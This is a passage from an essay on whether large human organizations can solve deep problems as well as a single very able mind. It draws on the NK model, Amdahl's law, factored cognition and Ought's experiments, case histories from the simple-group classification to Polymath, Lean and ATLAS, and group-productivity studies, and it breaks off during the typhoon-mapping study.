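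### How good teams can produce a poor whole

The *NK model*, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution, shows what can go wrong when separate teams work on connected parts. A solution in the model consists of *N* choices, and the value of each choice also depends on *K* others. Blanco-Fernandez, Leitner and Rausch (2022), in *Dynamic groups in complex task environments*, explain that if *K* is zero, the landscape of possible solutions has a single peak, so improving one choice at a time leads to the best solution. With larger *K*, the landscape has several peaks, and people can get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest.

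Suppose a firm designing an electric car has four choices to make. The battery can run at 400 or 800 volts, and so can the motor. Each can also have air or liquid cooling. The value of each choice depends on whether the other component matches it, so *N* is 4 and *K* is 1. A choice contributes 0.6 if both components use the older option (400 volts or air), 0.9 if both use the newer one (800 volts or liquid), and 0.2 if they don't match. The car's score is the average of the four contributions.

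Suppose one team designs a car's battery and another designs its motor. With all the older options, the car scores 0.6. If only the battery team makes changes, the score falls to 0.4 when it moves to 800 volts and to 0.2 when it also changes the cooling. The score falls in the same way if only the motor team switches to its newer options. Neither team can improve the car by itself, so the car stays at 0.6, although it would score 0.9 with all the newer options.

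The problem could be divided among teams, but the firm had divided it in the wrong place. A voltage team in charge of both components would move them to 800 volts together, raising the score to 0.75, and a cooling team would then raise it to 0.9, without the two teams ever needing to talk to each other.

Teams can also fail to coordinate because they decide at the same time. In simulations by Blanco-Fernández and colleagues, three specialists make four choices each without communicating, and each assumes that the others will do what they did last time. Suppose the car teams follow this rule when the battery is at 400 volts and the motor at 800. Each team switches to match the other, so the components still don't match, and this repeats every round. Taking turns would end this, though both components might then settle at 400 volts. *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination*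 (Blanco-Fernández, Leitner and Rausch, 2024) reports from related simulations that teams with changing membership may benefit more from the changes if members communicate or decide in sequence.

Some problems have no good division. Twelve yes-or-no choices have 4,096 combinations. If the choices form three independent groups of four, three teams can each take one group and examine only 16 combinations. But if every choice depends on all the others, knowing the value of one combination doesn't help predict the value of another. From any combination, each team can reach 15 alternatives by changing its own four choices, which makes 45 in total, so the combination has one chance in 46 of beating them all. That gives about 89 combinations that no team can improve alone, even if every team cares only about the whole, and only one of them is the best.

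The NK model usually draws its values at random, whereas real problems have regularities that people can learn. So the model shows how dividing a problem can fail, but not how often it does.

### Amdahl's law

Even a problem that divides well usually has a *serial part*, the share of the task whose steps must follow one another. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can achieve on such a task. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *n* workers are faster than one by a factor of

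speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

The serial part, 1 − *p*, takes as long as it did before, while the parallel part takes 1/*n* of its original time.

| Workers | Speed-up if *p* = 0.5 | Speed-up if *p* = 0.95 | Speed-up if *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| No limit | 2 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose a research programme would take one person 20 years, and 95 per cent of the work can run in parallel. The remaining 5 per cent is one year of steps that each depend on the one before. A hundred people would finish in about 14 months. A thousand would finish in a year and a week, and adding another thousand would save three or four days.

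A mind that worked a thousand times faster would also shorten the year of work that has to be done in sequence, and could finish the whole programme in about a week. This assumes that the steps consist of thinking, since even a fast mind has to wait for experiments.

Amdahl's law applies to research by analogy where each step depends on the result of the last one. A chemist often can't choose the next experiment before seeing the result of the current one, and a mathematician can't prove a theorem about a concept that nobody has thought of. The law also overstates how much large groups can gain, since it ignores the time spent on communication and assumes that the parallel work divides evenly.

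The analogy with Amdahl's law fails because the law treats *p*, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, as fixed, while researchers can change it. A laboratory can test ten thousand compounds at once instead of testing one and using the result to choose the next. Researchers can also start on follow-up work before a result arrives. If each experiment has ten possible outcomes, ten teams can each follow up on a different one, though nine of them will waste their time. Planning two steps ahead takes a hundred teams and six steps takes a million, so adding people in this way speeds up the work only a little. Finding a better way to divide the problem might save far more time.

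Large organizations can also take on more work instead of doing the same work faster. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about parallel computers in 1988. A thousand researchers might not find one cure much sooner than a hundred would, but they could work on ten diseases at once.

### Insights that need everything in one head

An organization can get through the serial part of a task if it has enough time, but more time may not help with a step that no member can take. Having an insight often means noticing that several facts fit together, and only someone who knows all of them can do that. Nobody can tell beforehand which facts to pass on, so someone must already have learned them all for some other reason.

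If this is right, how much each person knows matters much more than the number of people. Suppose each person knows a tenth of all the relevant facts, picked at random. One person in a thousand has all the facts for an insight that needs three, and one in a million has all the facts for an insight that needs six. If it needs ten, only one person in ten billion has them all, and the Earth has fewer people than that. But if everyone knew a fifth of the facts, about one person in ten million would have all ten. Doubling what each person knows would increase the expected number of people with all ten facts as much as multiplying the population by 1,024.

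People learn related facts rather than random ones, so these numbers greatly understate the chance of insights within a field and overstate the chance of insights across distant fields.

The argument's weakest assumption is that all ten facts must be combined at once. Someone who combines two of them may get a result worth publishing, to which someone else can add a third, so nobody has to know all ten at the start. Hora builds watches in stages like this. The approach fails if two or three of the facts look worthless together, just as a burglar who sets nine dials correctly gets no sign of progress from a safe that doesn't click.

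People can also fit more knowledge into one head by finding simpler ways to express it. Some of the best mathematicians in history took many years to develop calculus, but students now learn it in a year or two and can use it without retracing its discovery.

The history of general relativity, the usual example of a one-person insight, gives some support to both sides. In 1907, Einstein realized that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, but he didn't know the geometry he needed to turn this into a theory. Mathematicians had worked it out decades earlier, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to it in 1912, so the ingredients came from several people. The two published a joint paper in 1913, with Einstein writing the physics and Grossmann the mathematics, but its equations for gravity were wrong. Einstein published the right ones in 1915, after learning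 the mathematics himself. A single case can't show that dividing the work caused the mistake, but this is roughly what we would expect if some problems have to be understood by one mind.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge grows, each generation has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new, a problem he calls the *burden of knowledge*. People can study for longer, or specialize more narrowly and rely on larger teams to cover the same ground.

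Jones tested this on American patents in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). In the last decades of the twentieth century, inventors' average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields, and teams grew by about 17 per cent per decade. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and famous inventors, he found that those at the end of the century were about six years older when they did their noted work than those at the beginning, and about eight years older when they started producing major ideas.

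The delay alone is tolerable. Someone who starts inventing at 30 and stops at 65 has 35 productive years, and would still have 23 if the patent trend continued for two more centuries. Narrower knowledge may be the greater loss. If the number of facts doubles and people learn only as many as before, the share each person knows is halved. In the earlier example, people who have all ten ingredients of an insight would then be 1,024 times rarer.

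Other causes could explain part of the trend. Universities might demand longer training than research requires, and employers might give young people less freedom. The burden also does not always grow, because knowledge can become obsolete. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that physicists did their Nobel-winning work at younger ages during the quantum revolution, when newcomers could skip much of the older theory. However, an organization can hardly count on such a revolution happening when it needs one.

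### Factored cognition

The strongest contrary view, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that people could answer any hard question by breaking it into small ones and giving these to others who see only their own part. Researchers call this *factored cognition*. If it works, no problem is indivisible, and the burden of knowledge largely disappears because no single person has to know much.

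Christiano wanted to use factored cognition to make advanced AI safe, by building very capable systems out of many simple ones that people could trust. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* explains his plan, and he had no major disagreements with the explanation. The same method could use people in place of the simple systems, so factored cognition is also a theory of what a large organization could do.

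Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a version in which a person who receives a question can ask other people further questions. Those people can do the same, up to a limit on the total number of questions. Without the limit, the scheme becomes HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an endless tree of people asking each other questions. One of Ought's examples is 351 × 5,019. The person who receives it could ask one helper for 351 × 5,000 and another for 351 × 19, then add the answers. Neither helper would need to know what the results were for.

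A tree of this kind could be very fast. Suppose everyone splits their question into five, and the splitting continues for ten levels, so that the tree contains about 12 million people. If each person takes ten minutes to split or answer a question, and ten more to combine any answers that come back, the person at the top has a result in three and a half hours.

The argument that many people could solve deep problems together is that every difficult insight comes from a series of smaller, easier ones, so anyone intelligent enough to follow each step could, with enough time, follow them all. By one rough estimate, someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years of reflection. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it.

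If the proof takes two billion years of work, eight billion people could finish it in three months by dividing the work perfectly. But under Amdahl's law, any part of the work that must be done in sequence limits how fast the whole can be finished. If 1 per cent of the work were serial, the proof would take at least 20 million years, and even a serial part of one millionth would take 2,000. The estimate therefore suggests that people could eventually reach the proof, but gives little reason to think that a crowd could reach it soon.

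Some tasks also depend on knowledge that takes years to build. A person who doesn't know calculus won't learn it in ten minutes, so they will be of little help in designing a rocket. A stronger version of HCH lets everyone read and write in a shared memory, where knowledge could accumulate as individuals came and went. This makes the scheme more plausible, but workers would again have to find the right note in a very large record.

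### Ought's experiments

Ought, a research organization, tested how well factored cognition works with people. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe one of its early trials in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that require some programming. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the problem. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

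The players started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. At 90 minutes each, people working alone could have solved 32 in the same time. But Goldhaber and Evans warn against a direct comparison, because they did not carefully test people working alone, the players had little practice at the relay, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

The longest relay, with 41 players, probably failed because of a single faulty line of code that no player could find in ten minutes. Another attempt gave an answer that was off by only about one part in a hundred million. A former player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was much harder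 to pass on, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

Since the players worked one after another, the relay could never have been faster than a good individual. It tested whether people can make progress without knowing the whole history of a problem. They sometimes could, and they solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether the failures came from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software.

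Ought then turned from solving problems to the easier task of checking arguments. Ought (2020) reports an experiment in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations, while another expert added quotations that undermined them. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, based on their combined estimates, the claim counted as false.

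Under the best settings, 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones were accepted, so 69 per cent of the verdicts were right. The figure was 65 per cent when judges saw quotations but no subclaims, and 55 per cent when they saw only the claim. Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and three other settings for the fullest arguments gave between 55 and 67 per cent. Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims had helped. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

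These are poor results for a task that one person could do by reading a single page. Some errors were plain mistakes by the experts, but others came from dividing the task. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were older, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. In another review, a whole paragraph made the critic's approval obvious, though no single sentence praised the film. Ought suggested that larger arguments with more steps would help, but had not tried them.

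A reader of *Update on Ought’s experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* remarked that the results did not seem very conclusive, which seems fair. The trials show that untrained people divide even modest problems badly, at least with the tools they had, but not how well people could do it after years of practice. Supporters of factored cognition also expected hard problems to need a much larger tree of subquestions than a few people could work through in ten minutes each.

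### Who divides the problem?

A more basic objection to factored cognition is that finding the right division may be the hardest part of the problem. For general relativity, a helpful subquestion would have been "What geometry makes falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths?", but anyone who could have asked this in 1907 had already done much of Einstein's work. Hora, by contrast, could plan his subassemblies because he already knew how a watch fits together.

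Supporters can answer that people can also divide the work of deciding how to divide a problem, and can record and reuse methods that worked before. If people can check a solution once they have it, they can always divide the problem by sharing out all the possible solutions and trying each one. But a wrong guess doesn't show which parts of it are right, so people can't use it to narrow the search. If a proof is 1,000 characters long and each character is one of 50 symbols, there are about 10<sup>1,699</sup> possibilities, far more than any organization could ever try.

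The scheme also requires the problem to divide well at every level. If a problem involves 500 subquestions and each has a 99 per cent chance of dividing well, the chance that all 500 do is less than 1 per cent. An organization can try another division when one fails, but somebody has to notice the failure, and each person sees only a small part of the problem.

Production lines and markets divide enormous tasks among many people, as the making of a pencil shows. Design work is often harder to divide. An engineer may find that the best remedy for a weak laser is a different algorithm, or that the customer never needed so much power. A specialist asked only about the laser would miss both solutions.

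In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not see any concrete version of Christiano's plan in which all the parts would work together. He thought Christiano's answers to one difficulty made others worse. His objection does not prove that no workable version is possible.

Once an organization finds a good way to divide a problem, it can keep using it. Chemists don't have to rediscover the elements before dividing up the study of a new compound, and programmers can use a fast primality test someone else wrote years ago. An institution that lasted for centuries could therefore learn to divide many problems that can't be divided today, provided its members had the necessary insights.

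## What large collaborations have achieved on deep problems

Large groups have sometimes taken on deep problems, so we can examine how well they divided them. This section compares six cases, four from mathematics and two from physics, by how many people took part, how they divided the work, who understood the whole, and how much effort it took to combine the parts.

### The classification of finite simple groups

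A *group* is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing one after another always gives a third and every operation has a reverse. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of three broad types or is one of 26 exceptions. According to a popular account by the Abel Prize (2008), the proof takes up more than 10,000 pages, in 500 papers by more than 100 mathematicians. One person writing 100 pages of new mathematics a year would have needed a century to complete it.

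A few people supplied the plan that divided the work into cases and let a hundred others work on separate parts. In 1954 Richard Brauer suggested a strategy that starts from an element that is its own reverse, such as a half-turn. This works only for groups with an even number of elements. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that all simple groups except the most elementary type have an even number of elements. At seminars in Chicago in 1972, Daniel Gorenstein outlined a way to combine the separate strands of research. Plus Magazine describes him as the coach of the team effort.

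In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors to the proof, dated its completion to the summer of 1980. But the case of the *quasithin* groups was unfinished, and Gorenstein had announced the theorem mistakenly believing that another mathematician had dealt with it. According to the Klein Project's *The Enormous Theorem*, Aschbacher spent seven years on the gap with his colleague Stephen Smith, and in 2004 he wrote that to his knowledge it was closed. By then, mathematicians had been relying on the theorem for more than twenty years. Aschbacher and Smith's two books on the gap run to about 1,300 pages.

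Few people can check the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Each contributor wrote in their own style, and according to Scientific American, the parts are scattered and only a few people know how they fit together. Plus Magazine claimed that nobody alive completely understands the proof. A reply in the same magazine objected that Thompson, Aschbacher and Richard Lyons understand it at least as well as Gorenstein did, and that a few others come close. Even if the reply is right, the proof is about as close as mathematics has come to a result that mathematicians of its own time cannot understand.

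Mathematicians are still joining the pieces of the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which more than a hundred people found. Soon after the proof was announced, Gorenstein, Lyons and Ronald Solomon began to simplify it and write it down in one place, as Aschbacher explains in an extract on MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*. Ten volumes have appeared so far. According to a University of Warwick page, nobody can realistically check the original proof, and the new one is expected to have very few authors. Making the proof intelligible seems to require a few people who understand all of it.

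### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet, building on ideas of Gerhard Frey and Jean-Pierre Serre, showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about equations called elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles then spent about seven years, mostly in secret, trying to prove enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem, and he announced a proof in June 1993.

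Later that year one of the referees, Nick Katz, found a serious gap. Wiles could not repair it, and early in 1994 he brought in his former student Richard Taylor. That September, when he was close to giving up, Wiles realized that he could fill the gap with a method he had abandoned years earlier. The proof appeared in 1995 as a long paper by Wiles and a shorter one by Wiles and Taylor.

Wiles held the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in his head and had almost nothing to coordinate. When he repaired an error in it, he combined two methods that he knew well. A team whose members each knew only one of them might have missed the connection, but nobody assembled such a team, so we can't know that it would have failed. Wiles also relied on tools that dozens of other mathematicians had built, and because he worked in secret, the error went unnoticed until after he had announced the proof.

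### The Polymath projects

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether the readers of his blog could solve a hard problem by posting comments. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reports that he wanted a problem that did not naturally split into a vast number of subtasks. Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* quotes him as hoping for a solution "with no single individual having to think all that hard". The rules discouraged people from working alone for long without posting their progress, according to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012).

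The first project concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is roughly that in a game of tic-tac-toe with enough dimensions, nobody can fill even a small fixed share of the squares without completing a line. The existing proof, from 1991, used advanced tools from other fields, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one. The group had an outline of one after six weeks, but took about six months to turn hundreds of comments into papers.

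Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, counted the posts and contributors in five projects:

| Project | Aim | Contributors | Posts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem | 118 | 1,867 | Found |
| Polymath4 | Faster method of finding primes | 63 | 545 | Partial result only |
| Polymath5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 107 | 2,586 | Helped Terence Tao solve it in 2015 |
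| Polymath8 | Smaller gaps between primes | 199 | 3,363 | Much smaller bound |
| Polymath15 | Better bound on a constant connected with the Riemann hypothesis | 57 | 1,021 | Found |

Most of these people contributed little. In four of the projects, the most active 10 per cent wrote about 80 per cent of the posts, and in Polymath4 the most active 20 per cent did. Scientific American reported that six professional mathematicians did most of the work in Polymath1. Participation seems to become more concentrated as problems get harder. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, found that fewer people dominated the research projects than dominated similar discussions of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In one of those Olympiad discussions, 27 people reached a solution in 74 minutes, according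 to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013).

The minor contributors may still have been useful. Gargiulo and colleagues scored each post by how much it introduced mathematical terms that later posts used. In Polymath5, occasional participants wrote more of the highest-scoring posts than their share of all posts would predict, while in three other projects the most active participants did. They also found that each person posted more on average on days when more people took part, with total posts growing roughly as the 1.46th power of the number of participants. This growth is hard to interpret, because an exciting idea would both attract more people and make each of them write more, and the number of posts doesn't measure how much was discovered.

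Gowers also argued that public discussion exposes hopeless approaches sooner. Mathematicians can spend weeks on an approach that another expert would immediately recognize as hopeless. A large group is also more likely to include someone who has read the right paper. In Polymath8, participants solved an optimization problem and soon learned from another participant that somebody had already published the answer.

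Polymath8 shows most clearly what the crowd added to individual discoveries. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 70 million apart, the first proof of any fixed limit. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by the participants, describes what followed. They split Zhang's argument into five parts, and each group passed its improvements to the next in what Tao calls a factory production line. Within months they had reduced the bound from 70 million to 4,680.

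While the project's participants were writing up their results, James Maynard found a simpler method that avoided much of the technical work and lowered the bound to 600. Tao independently found much the same idea. The project then combined Maynard's method with its own and lowered the bound to 246. The collaboration achieved most of the total reduction, cutting Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000 before Maynard's result, but it built on Zhang's breakthrough, and Maynard then surpassed its bound with his own method.

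Several other Polymath projects stalled after promising starts, when their approach met an obstacle and too few people stayed interested. Some of their ideas were still useful to others. A separate paper used ideas from Polymath7, for example. Latecomers had a lot to catch up on, and Nielsen, in *Update on the Polymath Project*, hoped for points of entry like those in open-source software, where newcomers can start from the existing code. The Polymath approach never became a standard way to do mathematics. Niki Kittur, who studied Polymath1, told Inverse in *Dream Teams* that the original success was "a bit of a perfect storm".

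### The Equational Theories Project

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to test a way of combining far more contributions than human moderators could check. More than fifty people contributed, and 34 of them co-authored the resulting paper, *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025).

The project studied operations that combine two things into a third, as addition does with numbers. Such an operation can obey laws, such as that the order of the two things makes no difference. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. That gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions of the form "Does every operation that obeys this law also obey that one?" A single counterexample is enough to answer "no". For example, taking the average of two numbers gives the same result in either order, but with three numbers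 it matters which pair you average first. Averaging 0 with the average of 4 and 8 gives 3, while averaging 8 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 5.

Computers settled about 99 per cent of these questions with two methods. The project refuted 61.9 per cent of the implications in 165 hours of processor time by trying every operation on sets of two to four elements. Another 37.1 per cent were true, and automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, could establish these from 10,657 direct proofs. The other true implications followed because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. A range of other techniques settled most of the remaining questions, but perhaps two dozen needed delicate constructions of their own, and the hardest took several months.

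The participants finished in April 2025. The language models then available to the public contributed little, though such models have since become much better at mathematics.

### What formal proof checking changes

The participants did not have to trust each other, because they submitted their results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A contributor writes a statement and its proof, Lean translates the proof into very simple logical steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step is valid. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, an amateur or unreliable software.

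Checking proofs in Lean removes a large part of the coordination cost. In an ordinary mathematical collaboration, usually of fewer than ten people, the authors check one another's work, which becomes impractical with fifty strangers. Lean checked about 600,000 direct results, from which the rest follow. At ten minutes each, a human referee would have needed about fifty years of full-time work. Many of the informal proofs contained real errors, so the checking was necessary.

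Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Participants several times "proved" an answer to the one question about finite sets that they never managed to settle, because they had entered the question incorrectly into an automated prover. Organizers therefore had to review definitions and statements, in addition to creating tasks, repairing software and helping people who were stuck. Software kept two people from claiming the same task, but participants still developed a theory of one kind of object before anyone noticed that Lean's standard library already had it. Bolan and colleagues compare the organizers to the senior scientists of a large experiment, who spend most of their time managing.

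Lean would have made it obvious in the 1980s that the quasithin case was missing, and it would have stopped Wiles at the step he couldn't justify. But although Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, it can't show that the lemma will help prove the theorem. Aschbacher and Smith would still have had to write their proof, and Wiles would still have needed his idea.

Formal checking therefore makes proofs easier to verify, and it allows larger groups where a lack of trust limits their size. It does not by itself make an indivisible problem divisible, but it could help indirectly, because a group that can quickly reject bad proofs can try many more unreliable ideas. This is most useful when the right answer is one of many candidates that people know how to generate, as with the small counterexamples.

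A group of mathematicians is now translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, using a system for assigning tasks from the Equational Theories Project. They can divide the work because the proof already exists and they can break it into lemmas beforehand. Many people can therefore help check a proof that one person found mostly alone.

### Two physical projects

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. A few physicists and chemists had taken the main conceptual steps before it began. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in 1938 that uranium atoms split, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tonnes of uranium-235.

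The Manhattan Project spent more than 80 per cent of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent on the laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium would work, so the managers paid for several at once. Most workers did not know what they were making, and only a few leaders, such as Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, understood how the whole project fitted together.

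Secrecy made the division of labor dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a nuclear reaction. The army had to let them learn some of the physics so that they could work safely.

The project also needed new ideas. In 1944 measurements showed that the planned plutonium bomb, which would have fired one piece of plutonium into another, would not work. Los Alamos reorganized around a harder design, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested it successfully about a year later. Seth Neddermeyer had championed this approach in 1943, and John von Neumann and others made it more practical. The large organization helped with the thinking as well as the construction, because it had brought together many of the world's best physicists and could give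 them whatever they needed. Oppenheimer also insisted that scientists inside the laboratory talk freely with one another.

ATLAS is one of the two detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that found the Higgs boson in 2012. Nearly 3,000 people signed its discovery paper. Six theorists had published the idea behind the particle in three short papers in 1964. Testing that idea required a detector 46 meters long, and institutes around the world built separate parts to agreed specifications. Other groups wrote the software and analyzed different kinds of particle decay.

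No member of ATLAS understands every component in detail, though its coordinators know how the parts connect. Combining the members' work took decades of planning, and the collaboration still has to review each paper internally before publication. CERN also deliberately duplicates some of the work by having a separate team run the other detector, so that each team can check the other's results. Testing the theory required thousands of people, but that is little evidence about whether thousands of people could have come up with it.

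### Inventing a division or choosing a divisible problem

| Case | People | How they divided the work | Who understood the whole | Cost of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple groups | Over 100 | By case | A handful | A gap that lasted over 20 years; decades of rewriting |
| Fermat | 1, then 2 | Hardly at all | Wiles | Very little |
| Polymath | 57 to 199 in the projects above | By discussion; five groups in Polymath8 | A small core | Moderation and months of writing up |
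| Equational Theories | Over 50 | By implication and technique | Organizers, in outline | Writing proofs in Lean; management |
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at peak | By site and process | A few leaders | Secrecy and parallel methods |
| ATLAS | About 3,000 | By component and analysis | Nobody in detail | Long planning and internal review |

These successes are weak evidence that large groups can solve deep problems in general, because people tend to start large collaborations when they can already see how to divide the work. Suppose that only ten of a hundred deep problems divide well, and that large groups can solve only those ten. If organizers set up collaborations on those ten and two others, ten of the twelve succeed. The success rate among collaborations would be 83 per cent, although large groups would fail on 90 of the hundred problems.

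Bolan and colleagues explain that the Equational Theories Project chose its goal because it suited crowdsourcing. They contrast it with ordinary mathematics, which usually involves a few extremely hard problems on which partial progress is difficult to use. Tao suspected that famous conjectures would suit Polymath less well, because experts already know all the approaches that fail. The evidence on Polymath is also selective, because Gargiulo and colleagues studied only Polymath projects that led to a peer-reviewed paper, and by their count most of the roughly sixteen had not.

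Polymath1 is the best evidence against complete pessimism about large collaborations, because Gowers chose a problem that did not seem to divide into separate parts and the group still solved it. It is weaker evidence for crowds, because six experts with a large and helpful audience are closer to an ordinary collaboration than to thousands of people thinking as one mind.

The classification of simple groups is better evidence that people can invent a good way to divide a problem. According to Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, mathematicians had hoped for a complete list since at least the 1890s. For about sixty years nobody had a workable way to divide the task. Brauer, Feit, Thompson and Gorenstein then supplied one, although the problem itself had not become any simpler. Polymath8 likewise could set up its production line only after Zhang had produced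 an argument that could be split into parts.

In both cases, one person or a few people who understood the problem deeply found the idea that made it possible to divide the work, and many others joined later. Histories may exaggerate this pattern, since credit tends to go to a few famous names. Also, nobody has tried organizing thousands of mathematicians to look for new ways to divide problems. A much larger organization would have many more people capable of ideas like Brauer's, so it could expect such ideas more often, even if each still had to come from one or two people.

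## What experiments show about groups and individuals

Psychologists can test directly whether a group does more than its most able member could do alone. They can randomly assign people to work separately or in dozens of small groups, and give everyone the same task. Historical cases such as the Manhattan Project don't allow this comparison because nobody can rerun them with fewer staff.

### Lost effort and failed coordination

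The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published the earliest well-known experiments comparing groups with individuals in 1913. He measured how hard people pulled on a rope, alone and together. Two people pulling together exerted 93 per cent of the total force they exerted separately, three exerted 85 per cent, and eight exerted only 49 per cent, about as much as four people pulling separately.

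In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner called this shortfall *process loss*, the gap between what a group could achieve if its members' efforts were perfectly combined and what it actually achieves. He traced it to two sources. People may lose motivation and pull less hard, or they may fail to coordinate, for example by pulling at slightly different moments.

How much a group could achieve by combining its members' efforts perfectly depends on the task. In rope pulling, it is the sum of everyone's strength. For a puzzle whose answer is obviously right once found, only one member needs to find it. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, at least one of five people will solve it 67 per cent of the time. A group of five that solves it only half the time has a process loss of 17 percentage points, though it still does much better than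 one person. Other tasks, such as keeping a secret, depend on the worst member. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of letting the secret slip, a hundred people will keep it only 37 per cent of the time, so adding people can hurt even without any process loss.

Ringelmann could not tell how much of his shortfall came from poor coordination and how much from reduced effort. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues had blindfolded volunteers pull a rope alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. The volunteers had nobody to coordinate with, but those who thought they had at least two helpers still pulled only about 85 per cent as hard as when they believed they were alone.

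In 1979, Bibb Latané and colleagues measured how loudly people shouted alone and in groups. Groups of six made 36 per cent of the noise that their members could have made separately. People who shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with them made 74 per cent of the noise they could have made. Lost effort, which the researchers called *social loafing*, therefore explained 26 percentage points of the shortfall, and poor coordination explained the other 38.

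An organization can probably restore motivation more easily than it can fix coordination. In a later experiment, people stopped loafing when they believed that the experimenters could measure each person's shouting. Rewarding researchers for their own results might help in the same way, although each person's contribution to a theory is harder to measure than their shouting. Coordination losses can remain even when everyone does their best. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, mainly because only one person can speak at a time.

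### Average members and best members

A group shows *strong synergy* if it beats its best member, and *weak synergy* if it beats its average member but not its best. Researchers usually test for synergy by comparing the group with a *nominal group*, which is the same number of people doing the task separately. They match the number of people because a larger group is more likely to include someone good at the task.

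To match a superintelligence on a hard problem, an organization would need a great deal of strong synergy, meaning that it would have to do much better than its best member. Without any, it would be only as good as one very able person on any single problem, however many people it employed. Strong synergy also becomes harder to achieve as groups grow, because the best member of a larger group tends to be more able. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of three people is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of six about 1.27, and the best of a thousand about 3.2.

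A group can outscore its best member without solving any problem that was beyond every member. In a 1989 study by Larry Michaelsen and colleagues, students took course tests alone and then immediately retook them in teams. Of the 222 teams, 215 outscored their best member. A team can do this by combining what its members already know. If one student can answer the first seven of ten questions and another can answer the last seven, together they can answer all ten, even though at least one of them could have answered each question alone.

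### Mapping typhoon damage

Pulling and shouting require little organization. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) gave teams a more realistic task. After Typhoon Pablo struck the Philippines in December 2012, volunteers from the online group Standby Task Force had searched Twitter for reports of damage so that the United Nations could have a map of it. Mao and colleagues gave the same 1,567 messages to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 people recruited from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

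Each team had an hour to find messages about specific damage, classify each event and locate it on a map. Members could see each other's work and talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organize themselves.

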